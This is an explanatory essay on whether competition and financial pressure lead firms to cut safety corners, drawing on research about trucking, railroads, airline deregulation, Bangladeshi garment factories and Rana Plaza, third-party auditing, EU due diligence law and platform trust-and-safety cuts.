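For decades drivers could easily falsify their paper logbooks. The federal government then required electronic logging devices, which record when a truck is moving. Before the requirement took full effect, 1.17% of inspections found an hours violation, compared with 0.77% from December 2018 to December 2021. Drivers can still record unpaid waiting as time off, because the devices measure only driving.

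In a 2020 study, Scott, Balthrop and Miller found that speeding violations increased after the electronic logging requirement took full effect. The National Academies say this calls the requirement's net safety benefit into question. Drivers paid by the mile have a reason to speed when their hours are limited. A driver who used to cover 720 miles in 12 hours at 60 miles an hour can cover the same distance within the 11-hour limit by averaging about 65. Stricter enforcement of one safeguard can therefore lead drivers to neglect another, unless customers and carriers also allow more time for deliveries.

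Federal figures show that combination trucks, such as tractors with trailers, were involved in roughly 3,000 fatal crashes a year from 2016 to 2021. These crashes killed about 500 truck drivers and 2,800 people in other vehicles each year. The Regulatory Review's *Can Increased Trucker Salaries Lead to Safer Roadways?* (2024) reports that fatal truck crashes rose by almost 40% over the previous decade.

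That increase is a reason for concern, but it is weak evidence about the effects of deregulation, which happened more than 30 years earlier. The figure is also not adjusted for any growth in traffic. Truck drivers are not always at fault either. In a federal study published in 2006, investigators attributed the main failure to the driver of the passenger vehicle in 56% of crashes between trucks and passenger vehicles.

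### Railroads and freight that moved to the roads

American railroads became more dangerous while the government still controlled their prices. They could not offer individual customers lower prices to compete with trucks and barges, and regulators made them keep running lines that had lost most of their traffic. Many companies went bankrupt or came close. Railroads cut spending on track just as they introduced heavier freight cars, and broken rails caused a sharp rise in derailments. Savage calls this a classic example of firms cheating their customers, who could not see the effects of poor maintenance for some time.

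The Staggers Act of 1980 allowed railroads to negotiate private contracts and made it easier for them to sell unprofitable lines. Their finances recovered, and their spending on track rose considerably from 1982. By the mid-1990s the rate of collisions and derailments was 75% below its 1978 peak. Injuries among railroad workers also rose through the 1970s and fell from 1980.

The Act cannot explain the whole improvement, because the accident rate began to fall two years before Congress passed it. Federal track inspections began to increase at about that time. Railroads also switched cars less often in yards, where most collisions and derailments happen. Savage notes that these changes coincided so closely that researchers disagree about how much each contributed.

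The railroads' experience supports the idea that firms short of money neglect safety, but it does not show that economic deregulation makes the problem worse. Trucks had taken much of the railroads' business, and price controls prevented the railroads from responding. Weaker competition within the industry may also have helped them recover, since mergers reduced the number of major North American railroads from more than 40 in 1980 to seven by 2003.

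Deregulation also moved some freight from trains to trucks, which are more dangerous. According to Savage, Kenneth Boyer estimated in 1989 that this shift caused at least 30 extra deaths a year and perhaps as many as 230. That is between 0.6% and 5% of annual trucking deaths in the early 1990s. These deaths would have occurred even if every carrier had kept all its safeguards, because they resulted from trucks driving more miles.

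## Airline safety and deferred maintenance after deregulation in 1978

Until 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board, a federal agency, decided which American airlines could fly between states and what they could charge. Airlines could not compete on price, so they competed on frequent flights, new planes and better service. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 removed these controls in stages over about five years. The number of airlines flying large jets rose from 60 in 1978 to 148 in 1985, according to Moses and Savage's *Aviation Deregulation and Safety* (1990). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) remained responsible for safety, so the deregulation was only economic, as in trucking.

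People debating the Airline Deregulation Act often confuse whether flying became more dangerous overall with whether airlines under financial pressure were less safe than the rest. Flying can become safer on average, because planes and air traffic control improve, even if struggling airlines cut corners.

### Accident rates across the industry

Rose (1991), in *Fear of Flying?*, reviewed early research on airline safety after deregulation. She cites calculations by Arnold Barnett and Mary Higgins that a passenger's risk of dying on a domestic jet flight fell from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86. Flying had already been getting safer before deregulation. Rose projected the 1955–77 trend in accident rates forward and found that later rates stayed close to it, although they were slightly above it from 1987 to 1990.

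*Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States* (Savage, 1999) used data up to 1996 and found that how safety changed after deregulation depended on the measure. Deaths per passenger mile kept falling in line with the 1960–78 trend until five very deadly crashes between 1994 and 1996. Accidents per departure stopped falling around 1980 and ended up well above the earlier trend. The two measures diverged partly because the average journey became 20% longer. Most crashes happen during takeoff or landing, so longer flights add many miles but little risk.

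Savage doubts that deregulation explains the lack of progress in accidents per departure. The large improvements of the 1960s and 1970s came from jets and better air traffic control, and no comparable technology arrived in the 1980s. Airlines kept flying their Boeing 727s and DC-9s because the designs were good and fuel was cheap, and he thinks they would probably have done so under regulation too. This is plausible, but nobody can observe what airlines would have bought under regulation.

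Deregulation made some trips riskier because large airlines stopped serving many small cities and commuter airlines with smaller planes took over. From 1979 to 1985, commuter airlines had 1.27 passenger deaths per million boardings, compared with 0.38 on the large established airlines. Rose cites work by Clinton Oster and Kurt Zorn showing that the difference was smaller on routes where commuter airlines replaced jets. The replacements were usually the biggest commuter airlines, which were safer than the rest, and their flights made fewer stops. The risk on these routes was about 0.87 deaths per million trips, compared with 0.60 by jet.

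### Longer intervals between repairs

Oster and Zorn found that the established airlines' accidents per departure fell by 54% between 1970–78 and 1979–85, and accidents that began with an equipment failure fell by 71%. Better equipment may explain part of this, since the newest twin-engine jets needed much less maintenance than earlier models. But the figures are hard to reconcile with a general decline in maintenance under competition, which should have led to more accidents from equipment failure.

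Mark Kennet studied maintenance more directly, using the complete histories of 42 jet engines at seven airlines. Rose reports that after deregulation the airlines waited longer between visits to the repair shop, but their engines were no more likely to shut down. Regulated airlines had less reason to economize and may have serviced engines more often than necessary. If so, airlines could cut the maintenance that wasn't preventing harm without cutting corners.

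Kennet's sample was small, and his result may not apply to other parts of a plane. An engine shutdown gives an airline clear warning, and planes can usually land safely after one. Other parts can wear out without such a warning.

### New airlines

Barnett and Higgins also compared established airlines with 19 new ones. From 1979 to 1986, the risk of death was 1 in 11.8 million flights on the established airlines and 1 in 870,000 on the new ones, about 14 times as high. But the figure for new airlines comes from only three fatal accidents, each at a different airline. With one fewer accident, it would have been about 1 in 1.3 million, assuming the three crashes were equally deadly.

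When researchers counted all accidents, including nonfatal ones, new airlines looked no worse than established ones. William Evans found that new airlines had less than half the accident rate of established ones after adjusting for other differences. He suggested that the FAA may have watched new airlines more closely.

Airlines that entered the market later had a worse safety record. Savage found that new jet airlines had 7.59 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures in 1991–95, compared with 5.05 at established ones. An incident is a hazardous event that causes no serious injury or major damage. However, the new airlines' pilots broke flight rules less often. Savage estimated that the new airlines added only about 1.3 deaths a year because they operated few flights.

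ValuJet, one of these airlines, was growing rapidly when its Flight 592 caught fire and crashed near Miami in May 1996, killing all 110 people on board. A contractor that maintained some of ValuJet's planes had prepared used oxygen generators for shipment without fitting their safety caps, and the generators started the fire in the cargo hold. Outsourcing maintenance can save money, but the airline must then check the work of people it does not manage.

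After the crash, reports of other maintenance problems led to the suspension of ValuJet's flights and the departure of senior FAA officials. The case shows how outsourcing can weaken a safeguard, but one crash cannot prove that outsourced maintenance is generally less safe or that price competition caused the contractor's mistakes.

The FAA struggled to keep up with new airlines after the Act. Its staff kept shrinking until 1984, and the number of inspectors per airline fell from 4 in 1978 to 1.5 in 1985. An FAA official admitted that inspectors were so busy certifying airlines that they left most routine inspections undone. Accident rates did not rise in those years. Savage thought the country was lucky that no airline had a major fatal crash just before going out of business.

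### Profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested whether less profitable airlines had more accidents, using data on 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Her main measure of profitability was operating margin, or operating profit as a share of revenue.

The average airline in the data had only 1.35 accidents a year, most of them not fatal. Rose therefore used a Poisson model, a standard method for counting rare events:

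expected accidents = departures × exp(*b* × last year's margin + other factors).

The other factors included the average length of an airline's flights, its experience and its share of international flights. Rose also adjusted for the year, to remove the effect of improvements that affected every airline. She used the previous year's margin because an accident can reduce profits in the year it happens, and because cuts in safety spending take time to have an effect.

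Rose estimated *b* at −0.969. If an airline's margin rises by 5 percentage points, for example from 5% to 10%, the model multiplies its expected accidents the following year by exp(−0.969 × 0.05), or 0.953, a reduction of about 5%. The estimated reduction in fatal accidents was more than 15%, but this figure is less precise because fatal accidents are rare.

Because bad management could produce the same pattern, as in trucking, Rose compared each airline with its own average over the years. The estimated effect became larger and more precise, so lasting differences in management quality cannot explain it.

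The link was strongest at smaller airlines. The table shows the change Rose's estimates imply for an operating margin 5 points higher. The ranges for accidents come from different versions of her model.

| Departures per year | Accidents, 1957–86 | Reported incidents, 1981–86 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 75,000 | 10% to 13% fewer | About 20% fewer |
| 75,000 to 225,000 | 2% to 9% fewer | 10% to 12% fewer |
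| Over 225,000 | Between 3% fewer and 1% more | 4% to 7% more |

The differences between size groups in the accident column could be due to chance, but those in the incident column are too large to be. Another weakness of the incident figures is that airlines report many incidents themselves. If struggling airlines hide more of theirs, the true link between low profits and incidents is stronger than the table suggests. Rose thinks large airlines may find it easier to borrow when profits fall, or may face closer FAA attention.

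### Whether competition explains the link

The study does not show why profits matter. An airline with little cash may be unable to pay for training and newer planes. One close to bankruptcy may cut safety spending for the same reason as a failing trucking company. Shleifer's income channel would also produce this pattern, but the other two explanations do not require owners to have any scruples.

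Rose says her results are not evidence for or against economic deregulation. Margins also fall for reasons other than competition, such as recessions, so a link between margins and accidents does not necessarily imply a link between competition and accidents. Judging the Act would require a separate estimate of how it changed airlines' profits.

Savage adds that three-quarters of Rose's data come from before the Act. In the 1960s and 1970s, richer airlines could afford safer jets sooner, which might explain her result even if no airline neglected maintenance. Airlines' finances were poor in the early 1980s, yet those years were among the safest on record. When Rose analyzed the decades before and after deregulation separately, higher margins were associated with fewer accidents in both, but the estimates were too imprecise to be conclusive.

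Other evidence supports a link after deregulation, including Rose's incident data, which all come from 1981 or later. Evans studied a larger group of 105 airlines from 1970 to 1987 and found almost the same relationship between margins and accidents. An earlier study by Devra Golbe found no significant relationship, but it covered only 11 large airlines over a few years in the 1960s.

Pilots reported pressure to fly with equipment that needed repair. Airlines may postpone some repairs, and the Minimum Equipment List specifies which items can be out of order on a flight. In a 1986 survey by the Air Line Pilots Association, a union, 10% of pilots said they were frequently pressured to fly in violation of the list, and another 40% said they sometimes were. About half thought their planes had too many postponed repairs.

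Savage points out that the union was not a neutral source, but he and Leon Moses found that pilots at airlines that had lost money were more likely to report declining maintenance and inadequate training. A general dislike of deregulation would not explain this difference, although pilots at those airlines may have been more pessimistic about everything.

Savage suggests that accident rates may have stayed low because safety depends partly on past investment. An airline that runs short of money still has the planes it bought and the pilots it trained in better years, so cuts may take several years to cause more accidents.

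He also roughly estimated how many deaths financial pressure caused. In the mid-1990s, airlines that had recently been in bankruptcy protection operated about 960,000 flights a year. Large airlines averaged 17.7 deaths per million flights, which would mean about 17 deaths a year on those flights. Rose's results imply that airlines in such poor financial condition have an accident rate about 15% higher, which would add about 2.5 deaths a year.

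### Alaska Airlines Flight 261

On January 31, 2000, an Alaska Airlines MD-83 crashed into the Pacific Ocean off California. All 88 people on board died, according to *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean Alaska Airlines Flight 261* by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States.

The crash began with the jackscrew assembly, a long threaded rod and the nut it runs through in the plane's tail. As the rod turns, it tilts the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing on the tail that helps keep the nose at the right angle. Mechanics must grease the threads regularly. They also perform an end play check, which measures how loosely the rod fits in the nut, to see how much the threads have worn.

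The NTSB determined that the threads inside the nut wore away because Alaska Airlines had not greased the assembly enough. The threads failed during the flight, and the pilots could no longer control the plane's pitch. The FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-83* reports that investigators found dried residue blocking the passage that should have carried grease to the threads.

Alaska had lengthened the intervals for both greasing and inspecting the part, with the FAA's approval. The NTSB named both extensions as contributing causes:

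- **Greasing.** The longer interval made it more likely that one missed or badly done greasing would cause excessive wear. Suppose mechanics grease a part every two months and miss one session. The part then goes four months without fresh grease. If the interval is eight months, the same mistake leaves it without fresh grease for 16 months.
- **Inspection.** The longer interval between end play checks allowed the wear to continue until the threads failed, without giving mechanics a chance to find it. According to Code7700's *Case Study Alaska Airlines 261*, the plane had an end play check in September 1997, about 28 months before the crash.

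The NTSB also blamed the plane's design, which had no backup to prevent a catastrophe if the jackscrew's threads failed completely. Airlines could service the engines in Kennet's study less often and see from the number of shutdowns whether they had gone too far, but skipping jackscrew inspections also removed the warning that the part might fail.

Other airlines greased their jackscrews more often than Alaska Airlines did, according to The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000). Alaska justified its longer interval by citing the part's "demonstrated reliability". The newspaper's sources said the interval was for each airline to agree with its inspector, but an expert at the University of Southern California objected that "there should be the same standard for everything".

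The NTSB concluded that the FAA had repeatedly approved longer maintenance intervals without good reason, according to The Seattle Times' *NTSB blames Alaska, FAA in Flight 261 crash* (2002). The NTSB also found that the FAA's oversight of Alaska Airlines had been deficient for at least several years.

Less frequent maintenance saves money, and competition gives airlines a reason to do it. But the NTSB did not list competition among the causes of the crash, and an airline protected from competition could also have asked for longer maintenance intervals. The crash is clearer evidence that an airline can legally weaken a safeguard if its regulator does not require good evidence that the change is safe.

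### Why airlines differ from other industries

Airline crashes attract far more attention than most other dangers. In the year from October 1988, the *New York Times* ran 51 front-page stories about the dangers of commercial jets and seven about cancer. In addition, the main victims of an airline crash are the company's own customers and staff, unlike in trucking. Airlines therefore have more reason than trucking companies to fear losing customers over safety.

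Customers return quickly after a fatal crash. Rose reviews a study of 13 fatal accidents between 1978 and 1985, after which airlines lost a total of 10% to 15% of one month's traffic, mostly within the first two months. The estimate was barely statistically significant. Passengers cannot see how well an airline maintains its planes, and crashes are so rare that a single one is little evidence of an airline's general standard.

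Insurers can charge an airline more after an accident. One study estimated that a crash caused by pilot error increased an airline's later insurance costs by about $10 million in 1990 dollars. But Moses and Savage point out that insurers usually base premiums on the whole industry's record. An airline that cuts maintenance may therefore pay no more for insurance until it has a crash.

The regulator can do more than customers or insurers, because it can ground planes. In May 1979 an American Airlines DC-10 crashed in Chicago, killing 273 people. The shares of its manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, fell by about 10% in four days, and by another 10% when the FAA grounded all DC-10s. Investors' fear of the regulator may explain part of what looks like market discipline. This fits the lesson from trucking that governments need to strengthen enforcement after they open a market to competition.

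### Deaths avoided on the roads

Deregulation probably prevented more deaths on the roads than it caused in the air. In the late 1980s, driving caused 12.8 deaths per billion passenger miles and flying caused 0.27, so lower fares could save lives by leading people to fly instead of drive.

Bylow and Savage (1991), in *The Effect of Airline Deregulation on Automobile Fatalities*, used data from 1965 to 1988 to estimate how much deregulation reduced long-distance driving. They calculated that deregulation had lowered fares by 8.6% after inflation and increased the number of flights by 6.7%. They then estimated how these changes affected driving, and concluded that deregulation had reduced long-distance car travel by 2.2%, or 104 billion miles over 11 years.

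At the average death rate for all roads, this reduction would have prevented about 275 deaths a year, or 400 at the higher rate for rural roads. But airline passengers tend to be safer drivers than average, mainly because of their age. After adjusting for this, Bylow and Savage estimated that deregulation had prevented between 205 and 307 road deaths a year.

The estimate is uncertain because the increase in flights was not statistically significant and many of the factors in the model changed together over time, which makes their effects hard to separate. An earlier study by Richard McKenzie and John Warner estimated that 1,700 lives were saved a year, but Rose considers the shift from cars to planes it assumed implausibly large. She calculated that even one-fifth of that shift would have saved more than 300 lives a year.

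Savage estimated that deregulation caused 9 to 12 additional aviation deaths a year, through new airlines, financial pressure and the switch to commuter planes. Even the low estimate of road deaths avoided because of deregulation is about 17 times the high end of that range.

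## Factory safety in outsourced clothing manufacture

On April 23, 2013, large cracks appeared in the walls of Rana Plaza, an eight-story building in Savar, outside the capital of Bangladesh. A government inspector ordered everyone out. The bank and shops on the lower floors closed, but the five garment factories above them called their workers back the next morning. According to Human Rights Watch's *Bangladesh Garment Factories*, managers told workers that the building was safe, and in some cases threatened to dismiss those who refused to enter. After the power failed and the generators came on, the building began to shake, and it collapsed just before 9 a.m.

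Clean Clothes Campaign's *Rana Plaza* gives the death toll as 1,134, and some other counts are slightly higher. The factories made clothes for well-known foreign brands.

The inspector had already recognized the danger, so a better inspection would not have prevented these deaths. He had no way to keep the factories shut, and officials told Global News the next day that the owners had flouted his order. Export deadlines may explain why the factories reopened and the bank did not, since a factory that ships late can lose its customer. The managers may also have believed the building's owner, who had told reporters that it was safe.

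Private auditors had visited too. The German inspection company TÜV Rheinland audited one of the five factories a few months before the collapse, according to The Daily Star's *Questions over German inspector's certification for Rana Plaza factory*. Bureau Veritas did social audits, which check working conditions, for the Canadian retailer Loblaw. According to BTW Media's account of the record in a later Canadian lawsuit, nobody had expressly asked Bureau Veritas to assess the structure, and social auditors are not structural engineers. The courts dismissed the claims against the companies for legal reasons that did not depend on the quality of the audits.

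Many other buildings were dangerous. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported later in 2013 that the garment industry had inspected 200 risky factories and found 10% of them so unsafe that they had to shut. Some owners had illegally added floors that the columns below were too weak to hold.

### How pressure reaches the subcontractor

Clothing brands mostly buy from independent factories. A supplier may pass part of a brand's order to a subcontractor, sometimes without the brand's permission, so the brand may not know where its clothes are sewn.

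Anner (2019) argues in *Squeezing workers' rights in global supply chains* that clothing brands have gained power over the factories that supply them. Mergers and new technology concentrated clothing sales in fewer, larger retailers. Meanwhile, the number of possible suppliers grew as rich countries phased out their import quotas between 1995 and 2004 and China and Vietnam joined the World Trade Organization. A brand that dislikes a price can now move its order to another country. Bangladesh, which had the lowest minimum wage among the major exporters, became the second-largest exporter after China.

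Brands use this power to demand lower prices and also faster delivery. Retailers want to order close to the moment of sale, when they know what customers are buying, so they place smaller orders at shorter notice. Anner describes how this affects a factory:

1. The owner cannot predict next month's orders, so he hires only enough workers for a slow month.
2. When a large order arrives, he accepts it, because refusing could cost him the customer.
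3. His workers put in overtime, often against their will.
4. If that is not enough, he sends part of the order to a smaller factory that safety inspectors may never visit.

Uncertain orders also give owners a reason to choose cheap buildings. An owner can cut working hours in a slow month, but the rent stays the same. Suppose a sound building rents for $20,000 a month and a weak one for $10,000. The sound building costs 10 cents more per shirt than the weak one in a month when the factory makes 100,000 shirts, and 25 cents more in a month when it makes 40,000.

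### What brands paid

Anner surveyed 223 factories in Bangladesh in 2016 and 2017 and asked what buyers had paid them in 2011 and in 2016. The prices include fabric and labor but not shipping abroad.

| | 2011 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Average price per garment | $5.03 | $4.64 |
| Price paid by US buyers | $5.32 | $4.75 |
| Price paid by European buyers | $4.91 | $4.47 |
| Price of a T-shirt | $2.72 | $2.43 |
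| Time allowed to make and ship an order | 93 days | 86 days |

The comparison probably overstates the pressure from buyers, because cotton was unusually expensive in 2011. Its price had risen by 165% in the twelve months to February 2011, which made fabric and therefore clothes more expensive. Some of the later fall in clothing prices only reversed this increase, but cotton cannot explain all of it. Between 2015 and 2017, the price of cotton rose by 22%, while the price American importers paid for cotton trousers from Bangladesh fell by 10%.

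Suppliers' costs were rising at the same time. In December 2013 the government raised the minimum wage from $39 to $68 a month, and safety inspectors were ordering expensive repairs. In the survey, 87% of suppliers said their buyers had not paid more after the wage increase. Some of the others said buyers paid the higher price for only one round of orders. Buyers also took about 20% longer to pay after shipment.

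Average profit margins fell by 13% over the five years, to 7.69%. At that margin, a T-shirt that sells for $2.43 earns about 19 cents, less than the 25 cents that the sound building adds to the cost of each shirt in the example's slow month. Most owners still made a profit, so the income channel could operate. The survival channel may have mattered for others. In a separate International Labour Organization survey, 52% of Bangladeshi suppliers said they had accepted orders below cost.

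### Whether low prices make factories dangerous

Deaths in factory disasters rose as prices fell. Excluding Rana Plaza, Anner cites counts of 451 deaths in Bangladeshi garment factories in the 15 years from 1990 to 2005, or about 30 a year, and 620 in the seven years before 2013, or about 89 a year. But the industry grew rapidly over the period, so deaths would have risen even if each worker's risk had stayed the same. A few large fires and collapses also account for many of the deaths, which makes any trend uncertain.

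Anner also plots the price of Bangladeshi trousers against an index of violations of workers' rights, such as the right to form a union. Prices fell while violations rose, but any two things that change steadily over twenty years will appear related, whether or not one causes the other. Suppliers' own accounts of what they did under pressure are better evidence. Harvard Business School's *Predatory Purchasing Practices in Global Supply Chains and the Employment Relations Squeeze* summarizes a study of India in 2017 and 2018 in which Anner found that lower prices and shorter deadlines led suppliers to raise production quotas and send more work to unregistered factories.

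If low prices cause bad conditions, workers should do better when buyers pay more. *Buyers’ Sourcing Strategies and Suppliers’ Markups in Bangladeshi Garments* (Cajal-Grossi, Macchiavello and Noguera, 2023) compares spot buyers, who spread short-term orders among many suppliers and choose the lowest bids, with relational buyers, who give repeated orders to a few suppliers and pay more for reliable delivery.

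Cajal-Grossi and colleagues had unusually detailed records that matched each export order to its fabric and, at some factories, to the workers who sewed it, so they could compare orders for the same product from the same factory in the same year. Relational buyers paid higher prices, although their orders used similarly priced fabric with similar efficiency. The markup, the amount by which the price exceeds the cost of materials and labor, was 11% higher for a buyer that sources as Gap does than for an average buyer. When another large buyer, VF Corporation, switched to relational sourcing, its suppliers' markups also rose.

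Workers on relational orders earned about as much as similarly skilled workers on spot orders, so the extra money did not go into their pay. This fits the point in section 1 that an owner can spend rent on ethical conduct but does not have to.

Relational buyers may still improve conditions. A factory usually pays its workers the same whichever brand's shirts they sew, and they all work in the same building, so comparing orders within one factory cannot detect a benefit that all its workers share. The study also did not measure safety. Relational buyers pay extra for punctual delivery, which may give their suppliers more reason to demand overtime when an order is late.

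### Campaigns against brands in Indonesia

In the 1990s activists tried to raise pay at Indonesian factories by embarrassing Nike, Reebok and other brands. Harrison and Scorse measured the results in *Moving Up or Moving Out?* (2004), using records from individual factories between 1990 and 1996. They compared the factories the campaigns targeted, which were foreign-owned and exporting makers of textiles, shoes or clothing, with similar factories in other industries.

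Real wages of unskilled workers rose by 10% to 20% more at the targeted factories. The Indonesian government had also doubled the real minimum wage under pressure from the United States, but this applied to every manufacturer, so it cannot easily explain the difference between industries. Together, the two changes raised real unskilled wages at targeted factories by as much as 50%.

Targeted factories were more likely to close. Those that stayed open hired enough people to make up for the lost jobs, so the campaigns did not noticeably reduce employment. *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* (Harrison and Scorse, 2010), the final version of the study, also found lower profits and less investment, and that the higher risk of closure fell on smaller factories.

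Many of these factories could evidently have paid more than they did. This supports Shleifer's view that protest works against firms with a valuable brand and some profit to spare. Higher wages may have forced small factories with less to spare out of the market, as the survival channel predicts.

The higher minimum wage reduced unskilled employment by as much as 10 percentage points, according to the 2004 study. It applied to factories throughout Indonesia but not to their competitors abroad. The Los Angeles Times (1992) quoted a warning that factories would "move to China or Bangladesh" if Indonesia raised its minimum wage.

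The study was about wages, which workers know and can report to journalists. Structural defects, such as a column that is too thin, are harder to campaign about because few people know of them until the building cracks.

### Why audits fail when the factory pays

Brands often rely on auditors to find problems they cannot see for themselves. But in many industries the factory pays the auditor, and it wants a favorable report. Honest auditors are at a disadvantage because taking proper measurements costs more than inventing them, and the results may be unwelcome. Competition between auditors can therefore drive out the honest ones. Competition similarly made New York's vehicle inspectors more lenient.

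In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Most of the factories in the trial made textiles, but it covered pollution, not building safety. Since 1996 the state had required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit, bought from a private firm. An honest audit of a textile factory cost roughly 40,000 rupees, but factories reported paying an average of 24,000. At that price, many auditors could not have been taking all the measurements.

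Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator and randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new audit system, which differed from the old one in four ways. The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees. Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the measurements without warning. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees an audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

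To check the auditors' honesty, the researchers sent engineers to factories under both systems soon after each audit. The table shows the share of airborne-particle readings that fell just below the legal limit, between 75% and 100% of it.

| | Auditors' readings | Engineers' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles, while the engineers found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a factory complied. The new system reduced these false readings by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that the difference came from the incentives and not from better auditors.

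About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system, and the dirtiest ones had improved most. Honest reports probably reduced pollution because the regulator punished serious offenders. In the year before the trial, it had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of the factories.

The trial made all four changes at once, so it cannot show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, higher pay achieves little if nobody checks the auditors' work, and an auditor who needs the factory's business next year may ignore the checks.

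Better incentives for auditors would not have been enough at Rana Plaza, because a social auditor could report honestly on wages and fire exits and still miss a failing structure. The auditors in Gujarat, by contrast, had to measure the pollution their audits were meant to control. Having the brand pay for the audit instead of the factory avoids some of the conflict of interest, but the brand may also prefer a cheap report that lets production continue.

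Clean Clothes Campaign's *Failing workers by design* describes an audit that TÜV Rheinland carried out after the collapse, at a factory for which other inspectors had already published a list of safety hazards. More than 40 of the hazards had not been corrected in August 2016, but the auditors never mentioned the list. An explosion later occurred at the factory. The Clean Clothes Campaign criticizes the auditing industry, and one case does not show how common such failures are.

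### The Bangladesh Accord

The other inspectors worked for the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a binding agreement that clothing brands and trade unions signed after Rana Plaza. Unlike ordinary audits, it dealt with the buildings themselves, published its findings and committed many competing brands at once.

A joint commitment matters because several brands often buy from the same factory. Suppose five brands share a factory that needs $250,000 of repairs. If one brand pays the full cost, the other four get a safer supplier for free and can undercut it. If all five must contribute equally, each pays $50,000 and none gains an advantage. The Accord did not set shares this way, but Anner notes that it required brands to negotiate terms that made repairs financially possible for their suppliers.

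The Accord's inspectors found more than 100,000 fire, electrical and building hazards. According to figures that Clean Clothes Campaign published after the brands and unions renewed the agreement in 2018, factories had completed 89% of the repairs. But of about 400 factories that the government supervised, at least 346 had finished less than 20% of their repairs, and no information was available for another 52.

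This comparison favors the Accord partly because of which factories it covered. Those factories supplied the signatory brands and had an average of 1,569 workers, compared with about 1,000 at Bangladeshi export factories generally. Larger factories with foreign customers may have found repairs easier to finance. Even so, the difference is so large that the Accord probably explains much of it.

Prices kept falling while the factories made these repairs. Apparel Insider, a trade publication, also reports dramatic gains in building safety alongside continued pressure on prices and delivery times. Buildings can therefore be made safe even when prices are low, if someone can enforce the repairs. But the clause on commercial terms does not seem to have stopped brands from demanding discounts, and suppliers may have paid for much of the work out of shrinking margins.

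Pay remained low and hours long. In 2017 Anner's team interviewed 188 garment workers in their homes. The women earned an average of 37 cents an hour and the men 44 cents, and they worked about 63 hours a week. Most said that overtime was compulsory. The Accord's binding commitments covered safety, and brands could still compete on wages.

Unions could help workers refuse to enter a dangerous building. Applications to register garment unions rose from 12 in 2012 to 392 in 2014, when foreign governments were watching Bangladesh closely. As that attention faded, the government rejected more applications and employers became more hostile. In April 2025, labor groups warned that factory safety risked "backsliding into disaster" (Chua, 2025, *Bangladeshi Factory Safety Monitor Admits Work is ‘Not Without Its Challenges’*).

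### The European due diligence law

The Accord binds only brands that sign it. International guidelines cover more companies but are hard to enforce. According to BTW Media, a Danish government body found that the clothing company PWT Group had not shown that it properly checked its supplier in Rana Plaza. The body, which is not a court, recommended better procedures.

The European Union tried to turn such guidelines into law with its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive. The directive requires large companies to look for and address human rights and environmental harm in their own operations and supply chains, starting with the most serious risks. A large clothing brand would therefore have to address unsafe conditions in its suppliers' factories.

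The EU narrowed the directive before it took effect for companies. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called Omnibus I. Eubelius, a Belgian law firm, describes the package as an attempt to strengthen European competitiveness by reducing the burden on companies. The European Parliament approved the changes in December 2025, and the Council, which represents the member states, approved them in February 2026.

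According to DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*, the law now broadly applies to European companies with 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in annual revenue. It also covers foreign companies that earn €1.5 billion in the EU, and some franchise businesses. A European fashion chain with 3,000 employees will usually fall outside it, regardless of how many factories it buys from.

The concern about competitiveness has some basis, since Zeume found in a study of the British Bribery Act that a strict law can cost the companies it binds and help their foreign rivals. But the directive also covers the largest foreign companies that sell in Europe, so European and American retailers of similar size would face the same rule there. Raising the threshold creates a gap between large and small brands, because the smaller ones can buy from the same suppliers without having to make the same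 checks.

The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre calls the changes a "massive rollback" but still considers the remaining law a landmark. According to Latham & Watkins' *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal* (2026), the amended directive entered into force on March 18, 2026, but member states have until July 26, 2028, to write the due diligence changes into national law. Until they do, a brand's legal duty to check its suppliers' factories depends on existing national laws and on any agreements it has chosen to sign, such as the Accord.

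## Cuts to trust-and-safety and human review staff at technology companies since 2022

Trust and safety means the staff and systems that an online platform uses to find and limit abuse, fraud and illegal content. Since 2022, X (formerly Twitter), Meta and TikTok have cut trust-and-safety staff, and Meta and TikTok have given more of the work to AI. These cuts count as corner-cutting only if the remaining staff and software do the job worse.

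Meta did not need to cut its reviewers to survive. It made a profit of $39 billion in 2023 and could easily have kept them, whereas a Bangladeshi factory owner who earns 19 cents on a T-shirt has little room for extra expense.

### What the staff do

Moderators decide whether to remove posts that users or software have flagged. Many work for outside contractors, while the platforms' own employees tend to do more specialized work. TikTok's employees at its European headquarters in Dublin include people who write the rules, experts in particular languages and countries, and specialists in child abuse, extremism and self-harm, according to infoLibre's *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*. Engineers maintain the detection software, and other staff check new products for risks before launch.

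TikTok says that automated systems found and deleted 97% of the material it removed between January and April 2026, according to Capital's *TikTok a anunțat concedieri masive în echipele de moderare*. That figure doesn't count material the systems missed. TikTok moderators said the tools mistake hand gestures for guns and stains on walls for blood, and miss the emoji combinations that users invent to get around the rules.

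Hate speech is particularly difficult for software to detect because it is rare and resembles ordinary rudeness. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022 and found that only about 0.29% were hateful. At that rate, a tool that caught 90% of hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would correctly remove 261 of every 100,000 tweets and wrongly remove 997.

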